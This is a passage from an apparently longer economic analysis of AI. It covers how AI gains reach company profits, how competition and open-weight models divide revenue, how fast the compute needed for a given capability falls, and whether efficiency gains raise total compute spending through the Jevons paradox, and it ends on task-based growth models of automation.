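The second case is probably too pessimistic. Counting releases misses improvements within each release, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Customers' growing bills also suggest that they see more value than the release figures imply, although a company that has just told its staff to use more AI may not be checking closely whether the spending is worthwhile.

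### Why the gain may not show up in profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies around the world, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

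These are respondents' impressions, and few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from the effects of other changes that year. Still, there are good reasons to expect such a gap. An employee who finishes a report in half the time saves her employer nothing unless she does other valuable work in the time saved. AI also costs money, and about 20% of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of it.

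Competition among the firms that buy AI can also remove the profit they make from using it. If one firm cuts its cost per invoice by $2.52, it earns $2.52 more on each invoice. If all its rivals do the same, the firms are likely to lower their prices until most of the saving has gone to their customers. They still have to buy AI to keep up, so AI companies earn revenue from an industry whose profits have not risen.

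Some of what one firm gains from AI is lost by another. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build its own with AI, so the software's seller lost a sale. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small businesses that use AI frequently estimate that it saves them the equivalent of 16% of revenue in outside help, but that they lose 7% because their customers use AI instead of hiring them.

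Profits may also come later, after firms have reorganised their work. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of large US companies for how deeply they use AI. In 2025, 11% had built it deeply into their business and another 10% used it in production. Profit margins followed a J-curve, dipping in the early stages of adoption and rising at the firms that had gone furthest. The study found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. The margins are weak evidence that AI raises profits, because two thirds of the advanced adopters were technology companies and profitable firms can more easily afford to experiment.

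A firm will pay for AI that it expects to be useful, so AI companies can earn revenue before their customers' profits rise. But if those profits never rise, the customers' finance departments will eventually cut their AI budgets.

### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can skip the four factors and compare revenue with capability directly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. As a formula,

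revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

Each additional point on the index is therefore associated with about 17% more revenue. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the formula implies that revenue would grow 8.6-fold each year. At seven points a year, it would still nearly triple annually.

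The AI Futures Project itself expects slower growth, of five to seven times a year. At 14 points a year, that is a tenfold rise for every 17 to 20 points. Its caution seems justified, because greater capability may not be the main reason revenue grew in the past. The past relationship between the two is based on the revenue of a few leading companies over a few years, and almost any two things that grew steadily in that time would correlate closely. Some of the revenue growth, for example, may have come from new data centres that let developers serve more customers. The AI Futures Project also notes that its method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute used to serve customers.

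Tracking only the leading company's revenue can also overstate the market's growth. Suppose the whole market grows fivefold while the leader's share doubles from 30% to 60%. The leader's revenue rises tenfold, but a factor of two comes from taking share from rivals, and its share cannot double again. The fivefold market growth is the relevant figure for whether AI can pay for all the data centres.

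The trend also cannot continue for long. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Another 30 points would take it to $6.8 trillion a year in little more than two years, roughly a fifth of the US economy's annual output.

### How competition divides the gain

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecast pointed out that models could become extremely capable while competition held revenue down. This can happen because a customer compares each model with the next best offer. The most a seller can charge is

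rival's price + (value of own model − value of rival's model).

In the invoice example, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right causes mistakes costing $1.98 per invoice, compared with $3.92 for one that gets 99.8% right. If the weaker model's owner charges 15 cents, the stronger model's owner can charge up to $2.09, because its model saves the customer an extra $1.94. Once the weaker model catches up, that price has to drop to about 15 cents, and the customer gets the same work for 93% less.

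Rivals tend to catch up quickly. *Open-weight* models are a particular threat because anyone can download and run them. Many companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of serving it. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that smaller, cheaper open-weight models often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. The AI Futures Project puts China's best models, many of which are open-weight, about seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's index.

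A seven-month lag leaves little time to recover the cost of training. The $1 billion model in the earlier example took six months of sales to break even.

A leading developer can stay ahead by releasing better models, but customers will not always pay more for them. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends more on training every year with one with a fixed budget, whose models improve only through better chips and methods. They prove that the performance gap eventually shrinks to nothing if performance has a ceiling, such as 100% of answers correct, though the leader may stay ahead forever if there is no ceiling.

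Better models can save only a limited amount on each invoice. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of steps correct saves $1.78 per invoice in mistakes, but the next tenfold reduction in errors saves only 18 cents. After that, a better model is worth almost nothing extra to the clerk's employer, but it may be worth a lot to someone who wants to hand over ever longer software projects, since there is always a harder project to attempt. Frontier developers are therefore more likely to keep high prices for long, difficult work than for routine tasks. The proof doesn't establish how many years the gap takes to close, so a leader could still earn a lot from tasks like invoicing in the meantime.

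So far, competition has not pushed Anthropic's prices down to its serving costs, but rivals would have more reason to undercut it once compute is no longer scarce.

If they did, AI could be very valuable to society and still be a poor investment. Suppose that firms process a billion invoices a year with a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, and that serving costs 10 cents per invoice. After subtracting the costs of mistakes and serving, society gains $2.92 per invoice, or $2.92 billion a year. A developer with no rivals could charge up to $3.02 per invoice and keep that entire gain. If two developers offer equally good models at 15 cents per invoice, they earn $50 million between them after serving costs, and their customers keep the other $2.87 billion. If each model cost $500 million to train and lasted a year, the developers would together lose $950 million, even though the service was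 worth nearly three times what they spent on training.

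## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Competition can push the price of a model down towards the cost of serving it. That cost is falling because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips. Researchers measure these gains as algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

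To estimate it, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it in successive years. If that amount halves every *h* months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ *h*).

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that by 2019, developers needed 97.7% less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of how well language models predict text, and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026.

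These three estimates are for training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to serve a model of a given capability falls, using the prices of open-weight models and subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Fixed level of performance | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
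| Ho and colleagues | a given score at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's score at predicting text | 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, serving only | a given score on science or mathematics questions | 2024–2025 | about 3.2 times (90% intervals from 1.4 to 7.9) |

The language-model estimates are all close to three, but they are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Newer models also used more compute, so a statistical estimate of algorithmic progress can include gains that came from larger training runs. One critic of Ho and colleagues argues that correcting for this might cut their estimate of the total gain by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain over the 11 years from 2.8 to about 2.3. The serving estimate covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier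 ones. When all open-weight models are included, the gain on science questions disappears.

The estimates are also based mostly on published models. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast efficiency is growing inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field.

Growth in training compute has contributed more to progress than efficiency has, even with efficiency improving about threefold a year. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Multiplying that by an annual efficiency gain of 2.8 gives growth in effective compute of about 11 times a year, and physical compute accounts for more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also found that added compute contributed more than better algorithms.

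### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly figure implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models with up to 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and removing well-known improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it less than ten times as efficient, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

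Much of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

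A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also brings larger compute savings at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it could reconstruct at 2023 compute levels to this change and the transformer together, again on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, some of the growth in efficiency is a by-product of growing compute budgets. Suppose (this number is invented) that a new method's advantage over the old one doubles whenever training compute rises tenfold. With compute growing 4.1 times a year, the advantage grows by a factor of

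2^(log₁₀ 4.1) ≈ 1.5

each year, even if nobody has another new idea. If compute stops growing, the advantage stops growing too. Developers keep the savings they already have and can still invent new methods, but measured efficiency would rise more slowly. A company that froze its compute budget could not count on tripling its efficiency every year to make up for it. (AI that speeds up research on algorithms could push in the other direction.)

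The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it extrapolates from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale, while a modern transformer's modest advantage over an early one stays about the same at every scale tested. Developers had already switched from LSTMs to transformers by 2023, so much of the measured gain was of little use to a company deciding what to build next.

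### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

The cost of a capability falls fastest just after a developer first reaches it. Epoch AI measured this in a 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, using five tests of mathematics, science and games. For each score, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach it, counting all the tokens the model used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. It fell by 66% a quarter when a score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. A year at the faster rate would cut the cost of a $1 task to about 1.3 cents, and a year at the slower rate would cut it to about 21 cents.

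For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at a cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

*The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern on the same test. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7 per year for the lowest.

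The compute needed for a given capability likely falls for several reasons. The first developer to reach a level of capability often uses a lot of compute to do it, with a very large model or one that reasons at length before it answers. Others can then train a small model on the large one's answers, a method called *distillation*, and get much of the same performance at a fraction of the running cost. Later developers also know that the result is possible and can often guess how the first one achieved it.

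Part of the fall in price has nothing to do with compute. Epoch suggests, but did not test, that a leading developer can charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. Developers may also train their models specifically for well-known tests, which lowers the price of a given test score more than the price of useful work.

The cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Suppose the best model of one year costs $1 billion to train. If efficiency triples each year, a follower can match that model for about $330 million a year later, or about $110 million after two years. If frontier costs keep growing at the same rate, the leader will spend $3.5 billion on its best model after one year and about $12 billion after two.

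A company that gives up the lead therefore needs far less compute, but by the time it catches up, the price of its product has fallen too. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* doubts that even leaders can make large profits from such a brief advantage. Anthropic's 85% gross margin suggests that leaders can while compute is scarce, at least before research costs are deducted.

### Four prices that people confuse

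Reports that "AI is getting cheaper" can refer to any of four prices, and these have not all moved in the same direction.

- The *price of compute* is what a chip-hour costs. Hardware has long become cheaper for a given performance, by about 30% a year in the figures that *The Price of Progress* uses, but the rent on an H100 rose in 2026 because chips were scarce.
- The *price per token* at a fixed level of capability has fallen very fast. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report that GPT-3.5's level of performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.
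- The *price per completed task* also depends on how many tokens the model uses to do the work.
- The *price of running the best available model* is what a customer pays for the highest performance on the market, which is a higher level each year.

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $1. A task that takes 10,000 tokens then costs 1 cent. A year later, a new model runs twice as fast on the same chip, which still costs $3 an hour, so the price per token halves. But the new model reasons at length and uses 50,000 tokens on the task, so a customer who switches to it pays 2.5 cents, two and a half times as much as before. If the new model does the job no better, the customer can stay with the old one.

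Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell, using the number of tokens that models needed to complete each test and the lowest prices on offer from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. On a test of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

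These are falls in price, and the compute behind each task fell by less. On the mathematics test, the price of open-weight models fell only 4.7 times a year. Sellers of these models have little profit margin to lose, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall for all models partly to shrinking margins. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves

4.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3 times a year.

If a customer's price falls by a factor of ten, the chip-hours needed for the same work may have fallen by a factor of only three or four. The number of chips a data centre owner needs for that work depends on the smaller factor.

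Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices for a fixed score. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. The range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test.

Higher spending per run also explains part of the progress in scores. On the science test, scores improve about half as fast when the cost of a run is held fixed. Fixing the cost makes much less difference on the mathematics and software tests, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't have to make each answer more expensive.

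Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the recurring cost of serving any particular capability may be a temporary burden, because the cost of reaching that capability falls quickly. But a customer who always wants the newest capability will keep paying frontier prices.

### What customers pay per task

Epoch's 13-fold yearly fall applies to an ideal customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure prices across the whole market, using posted prices for more than 3,000 models.

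Statistical agencies usually follow the price of each product. That works badly for AI, because developers tend to launch a better model at about the old price instead of cutting the price of the existing one. If a model costs $10 per million tokens all year and a much better one arrives at $10, the usual method shows no fall in price. Zhu therefore used test scores to estimate each model's capability and compared prices at equal capability.

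By this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with 7% by the usual method. The 40% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, and the index did not fall in the last seven months. The estimate also depends on which tests are included. When Zhu removed six tests that may have been in the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the central estimate dropped to about 30% a year.

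The first version of Zhu's paper also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use so many more tokens. The revised version withdraws that finding. Three ways of calculating the index, each starting in a different month, give very different results.

| Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
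| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so the data cannot show whether the price of a task rose or fell. The main problem is that each model's token use per task was measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that figure to all the earlier months. If a model came to use fewer tokens per task over its life, the index would not reflect the change.

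Zhu's results do not contradict Epoch's much faster decline. Zhu's index counts every model on the market, including expensive ones that few people use, and its per-task version covers only 14 of the 87 models that were ever Epoch's cheapest option. The prices customers actually pay probably fall at a rate between the two, since many customers stay with a familiar model when a cheaper one would do. Weighting prices by use seems to bring the two measures closer together. In a check on 56 models in 2025, it raised the yearly fall in the price per token from about 7 times to about 22 times. That check used a different method from the main index and covered few of the models.

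## Whether efficiency gains lower or raise total compute spending

As the compute needed for each task falls, AI companies could buy fewer chips. But if the Jevons paradox applies, customers will order so much more work that total compute rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the paradox in 1865. Better steam engines burned less coal for each job, but they made steam power worth using for so many new jobs that total coal use rose. Responding to the expectation that economical engines would reduce consumption, Jevons wrote that "the very contrary is the truth," in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

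### The rebound condition

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor A, so that each task needs 1/A as much compute. If sellers pass on the whole saving, the price of a task also falls to 1/A of what it was. Customers then buy A^η times as many tasks, where η is the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Total compute is the number of tasks times the compute per task, so it changes by a factor of

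A^η × 1/A = A^(η − 1).

The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency.

| η | Number of tasks | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The Jevons paradox occurs only when the elasticity of demand is above 1. If the price of a chip-hour stays the same, spending on compute changes by the same factor as the amount of compute used.

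When η is below 1, the extra use cancels only part of the saving. *Carbon Connect* (2024) cites earlier research that found rebounds of 10% to 40% of the expected saving as technologies became more efficient. If compute per task halves and the rebound is 40%, total compute falls by 30% instead of 50%, which implies an η of about 0.5. AI would have to be unusual among such technologies for efficiency gains to raise total compute.

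Sellers may also keep some of the saving. If they cut prices only fivefold after a tenfold gain in efficiency, then with an η of 1.5 customers run about 11 times as many tasks, and total compute rises by just 12%. If sellers instead cut prices by accepting a lower profit margin, each task still needs as many chips as before, so any extra use raises total compute.

### Estimates of how customers respond to price

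Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, so comparing these sellers shows how price affects use when the model is the same.

| What the estimate controls for | η |
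|---|---|
| the date | 0.55 |
| the date and the model | 1.08 |
| each model's popularity on each day, and each seller's usual appeal for that model | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate, but its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

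A bigger problem with treating the elasticity of 1.11 as evidence of the paradox is that it includes customers who switch between sellers of the same model. If one seller cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise by 11%, much of that increase may come from a rival whose chips are now idle. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions.

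Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave the long run open, because a firm may take months to decide what to do with cheaper AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also describes overall demand as inelastic, but finds that people came to use some very cheap models for far more tasks.

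A price cut in the summer of 2026 produced a much larger response. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, so some of the cut may have come out of OpenAI's margin.

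On OpenRouter, a temporary 50% discount from 27 July to 14 August came on top of this. For most of that time, Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, a larger model that stayed at full price. If use of Luna and Terra would have grown as much as Sol's at unchanged prices, these figures imply an η of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. Total spending rose for both models.

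This is still not the elasticity of the whole market. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain was share lost by other companies' models. Use of those models still grew slightly in absolute terms, so the discounts may also have created some new demand. Customers may also have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own service to get the discount.

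When the discount ended, both models doubled in price, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Both had launched only in July, and their use was probably growing for reasons unrelated to price. Comparing use before and after a price cut would include that growth in the estimated effect of the cut.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes customers who buy more of the same thing, but in practice they also buy something better. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025 because they used the savings to upgrade. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of test results. By the end of the year, it came from one that scored 0.44.

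Better models can also do jobs that no earlier model could do at any price. And customers increasingly use them as agents, which need far more tokens per task. If tokens per task rise by a factor k, and customers want D times as many tasks at any given price, total compute changes by a factor of

D × (A/k)^(η − 1).

In the simple formula, a tenfold gain in efficiency with an η of 0.5 would cut compute to 0.32 times its old level. If agents use three times as many tokens per task, each task becomes only 3.3 times cheaper, and compute falls to 0.55 times its old level. If customers also want three times as many tasks because the agents are more useful, compute rises to 1.6 times its old level. Both threefold increases are invented for illustration, but they show that total compute can grow quickly even when demand responds weakly to price.

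Cheaper tokens may cause some of the growth in tokens per task. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a model in which a lower price leads developers to choose more complicated agent designs. If a 1% price cut leads customers to run 0.6% more tasks and use 0.6% more tokens on each, neither response alone would raise spending, but together they increase token use by about 1.2%, so spending rises. This result is theoretical and depends on how much better the work gets when an agent uses more tokens.

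Efficiency gains affect training differently from serving customers, because customers don't order training runs. A developer whose methods become twice as efficient can halve its training budget or train a better model for the same money. It will usually choose the better model, because rivals are a few months behind. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year even while efficiency nearly tripled. Training choices matter a great deal for total compute spending, since less than a third of Anthropic's compute goes to serving customers.

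Customers' budgets limit how far spending can rise. A firm that sets its AI budget in dollars behaves as if η were exactly 1. When prices fall tenfold, it buys ten times as much, and its spending grows only if it raises the budget. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of 52%. Scaled up to all private employees, the 2026 figure is about $280 billion. In an interview with excessreturnspod (*Full Transcript*), the writer Azeem Azhar gave a much lower estimate of $110 billion for spending on generative AI outside China in the year to June 2026. The two estimates presumably count different things, but either way budgets are growing by roughly 50% a year, far less than tenfold.

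The supply of chips is another limit. If every chip is already busy, better efficiency cannot put more chips to work until new ones arrive, but it does change what each chip earns. With the number of chips fixed, output rises by a factor A and the price has to fall until customers buy all of it. Revenue per chip then changes by a factor of

A^(1 − 1/η).

If the number of chips is fixed, a tenfold efficiency gain multiplies the revenue per chip by 0.1 when the price elasticity of demand, η, is 0.5, and by 2.2 when η is 1.5. Owners of existing chips gain from efficiency when η is above 1, which is also when the industry will want to build more chips.

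During a shortage, owners can do better than this because waiting customers will buy extra output at the current price. Google, like Anthropic, seems to be in this position. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that developers' use of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model grew three and a half times faster in its first week than use of Gemini 3 had, despite limited capacity. Google plans to double Argon's price on 1 December, according to Willison (2026). The increase is consistent with a shortage, but also with the end of an introductory offer.

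### Falling prices and rising use

Google's token volumes are one of the few long-running public measures of AI use. Its models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in the third quarter of 2025 (Storyboard18, *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter*, 2025). The rate rose to 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (DonanımHaber, *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*, 2026) and nearly 32 billion in the third (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026), about 4.5 times the rate a year earlier.

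Compute may have grown more slowly than the number of tokens. If Google needed a third as much compute per token as a year before, the compute behind these tokens rose by about 50%. If customers moved to models so much larger that each token took as much compute as before, it rose 4.5-fold. Google doesn't publish enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The totals also don't show how much of the growth came from lower prices and how much from better models.

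Anthropic cut its prices in September 2026. Typical workloads cost about 25% less with its new Fable 5.1 model, and a task cost 40% less with Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Hardware, the company attributed both reductions to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and said it had made them "while preserving our margins".

After a 40% price cut, customers have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much revenue as before, and after the 25% cut they have to run 33% more. If Anthropic's margin stays the same, its serving costs also return to their old level at that point, and further growth in usage raises both revenue and compute spending. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose after September, but it had already been rising fast for more than a year, so the increase is weak evidence of what the price cuts did.

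### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests and cost about 4% as much per output token. DeepSeek had also reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value. Many commentators attributed the fall to the expectation that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

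AI companies went on to buy far more chips, so the prediction that efficiency would destroy demand for them was wrong, at least over the following two years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $36 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to three times that in the third quarter of 2026.

This supports Nadella's side of the argument less than people often assume. Chip sales might have tripled without DeepSeek, or grown even faster, because models also became much better at programming in those two years and customers began to use agents. Owners of existing chips also saw little benefit for the first nine months, since the rent on an H100 kept falling until October 2025. The drop in Nvidia's shares may also have reflected other fears, such as tougher competition and lower profits for its American customers. So the episode is evidence against a low η combined with stagnant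 demand, but it doesn't show whether η is above 1 or is 0.5 with fast-growing demand.

### How efficiency could still reduce spending

In an earlier computing boom, efficiency gains offset most of the extra demand for energy. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures showing that data centres' workload rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20–70%, so each unit of work needed between a quarter and two fifths as much energy as before. AI may be different. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes a 2022 finding from Meta that its electricity use for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses.

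Some uses of AI will reach a point where customers want no more. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has no such point, as long as more compute gives better answers. That is plausible for mathematics or software, but much less so for translating a menu, where extra reasoning soon stops helping. Demirer and colleagues found that people on OpenRouter mostly used fairly weak models for translation. Even at the 90th percentile of tokens, the model used was well below the best available.

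Other costs can also hold back demand. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, points out that AI use may barely rise if review and integration cost more than the AI. Suppose a task takes $1 of AI and $9 of a person's time to check the result. A tenfold fall in the cost of AI lowers the total from $10 to $9.10. Even if η is 1.5 for the finished task, customers order only 15% more, and compute use falls by 88%. Cheaper AI will do little to raise compute demand in jobs like this until checking also gets cheaper.

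Customers can also save by sending easy work to small models, which is called *routing*. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses typical prices of $5 per million input tokens for a frontier model and 20 cents for a small one. At those prices, a customer who moves 80% of her tokens to the small model cuts her bill by 77%, and would have to use more than four times as many tokens to spend as much as before. Customers seem to be routing work this way already. The developer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison, writes that the high cost of Anthropic's Fable led people to think about "what work went where", since cheaper models were good enough for most of their code.

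A small enough model doesn't need a data centre. Developers can now run Meta's Muse Spark Open on Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). The work still uses compute, but the customer buys the chip instead of renting one from a cloud company. Hyperscalers would probably lose mostly cheap, routine work this way, because the most capable models are too large for a desktop.

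Revenue can grow much more slowly than use. OpenRouter, which keeps a small percentage of what customers spend, now handles about 250 trillion tokens a month, but its revenue per token has fallen by about 60%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. Its traffic had to grow about 2.5-fold to keep its revenue level. Traffic grew by much more than that, so revenue rose, but a company whose traffic only doubled would have lost revenue after the same fall in revenue per token.

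### Capability, compute and dollars

The compute needed for a given capability is falling fast, but total compute is rising because developers are training larger models and customers are using them for more tasks. It is much less clear whether efficiency gains speed up or slow that rise. Published estimates put the price elasticity of demand (η) near 1 when customers can switch between sellers or models, which suggests that it is below 1 for the market as a whole in the short run. It could be higher in the long run.

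Total spending is rising too, and its growth depends less on the exact value of η than on other factors. The four largest hyperscalers' capex is growing by about 80% in 2026. If efficiency triples in a year and η is 0.8, the price effect alone would cut spending by 20%, so demand at unchanged prices would have to grow 2.2-fold to produce the 80% rise. If η is 1.2, demand would have to grow only 1.4-fold. In both cases, most of the growth has to come from better models, new uses and larger training runs, or from companies building ahead of demand.

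Using more compute does not always raise revenue. If total compute in use doubles while the rent per chip-hour halves, data centre owners receive the same revenue but have twice as many chips to pay for.

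## What task-based growth models say about the value of automation

If most of the growth in compute spending has to come from new uses, how far spending can grow depends on how much those uses are worth to the economy. Growth economists study that value with task-based models, whose results range from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth of more than 20% a year. The models differ mainly in how many tasks AI takes over, how quickly it does so, and how much the remaining tasks limit total output.

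### How tasks combine into output

Joseph Zeira pioneered these models in 1998. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added new tasks that technology creates for people, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what continuing automation does to growth. In a typical version, total output is

Y = [α₁ × Y₁^ρ + α₂ × Y₂^ρ + …]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and the α's are weights that add up to one. As in the software example, σ is the elasticity of substitution, but here it is between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, meaning that too little of any one task limits total output, however much of the others gets done.

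The case of σ = 0.5 is easy to work out by hand, because ρ is then −1 and the formula becomes

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + ….

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and produces one unit of each. Each task adds 0.1 to the right-hand side, so output is 1. If machines then supply unlimited amounts of one task for free, its term disappears and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.9, a gain of 11%. If they do this for three tasks instead, output rises by 43%.

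Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of income become free and unlimited, and all other inputs stay where they are, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 this is 1 ÷ (1 − s). The gain is larger if the workers whose tasks were automated move to the remaining tasks. If labour is the only input and all workers are equally good at every task, the factor at σ = 0.5 becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s)², so automating a tenth of tasks raises output by 23% and automating three tenths doubles it.

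The table below shows who gets paid as one of the ten tasks becomes more plentiful. The economy starts with $100 of output, σ is 0.5, and competition sets all prices.

| Amount of the automated task | Total output | Income paid for that task | Its share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| as before | $100.00 | $10.00 | 10% |
| 2 times | $105.30 | $5.50 | 5% |
| 10 times | $109.90 | $1.20 | 1% |
| unlimited | $111.10 | nothing | 0% |

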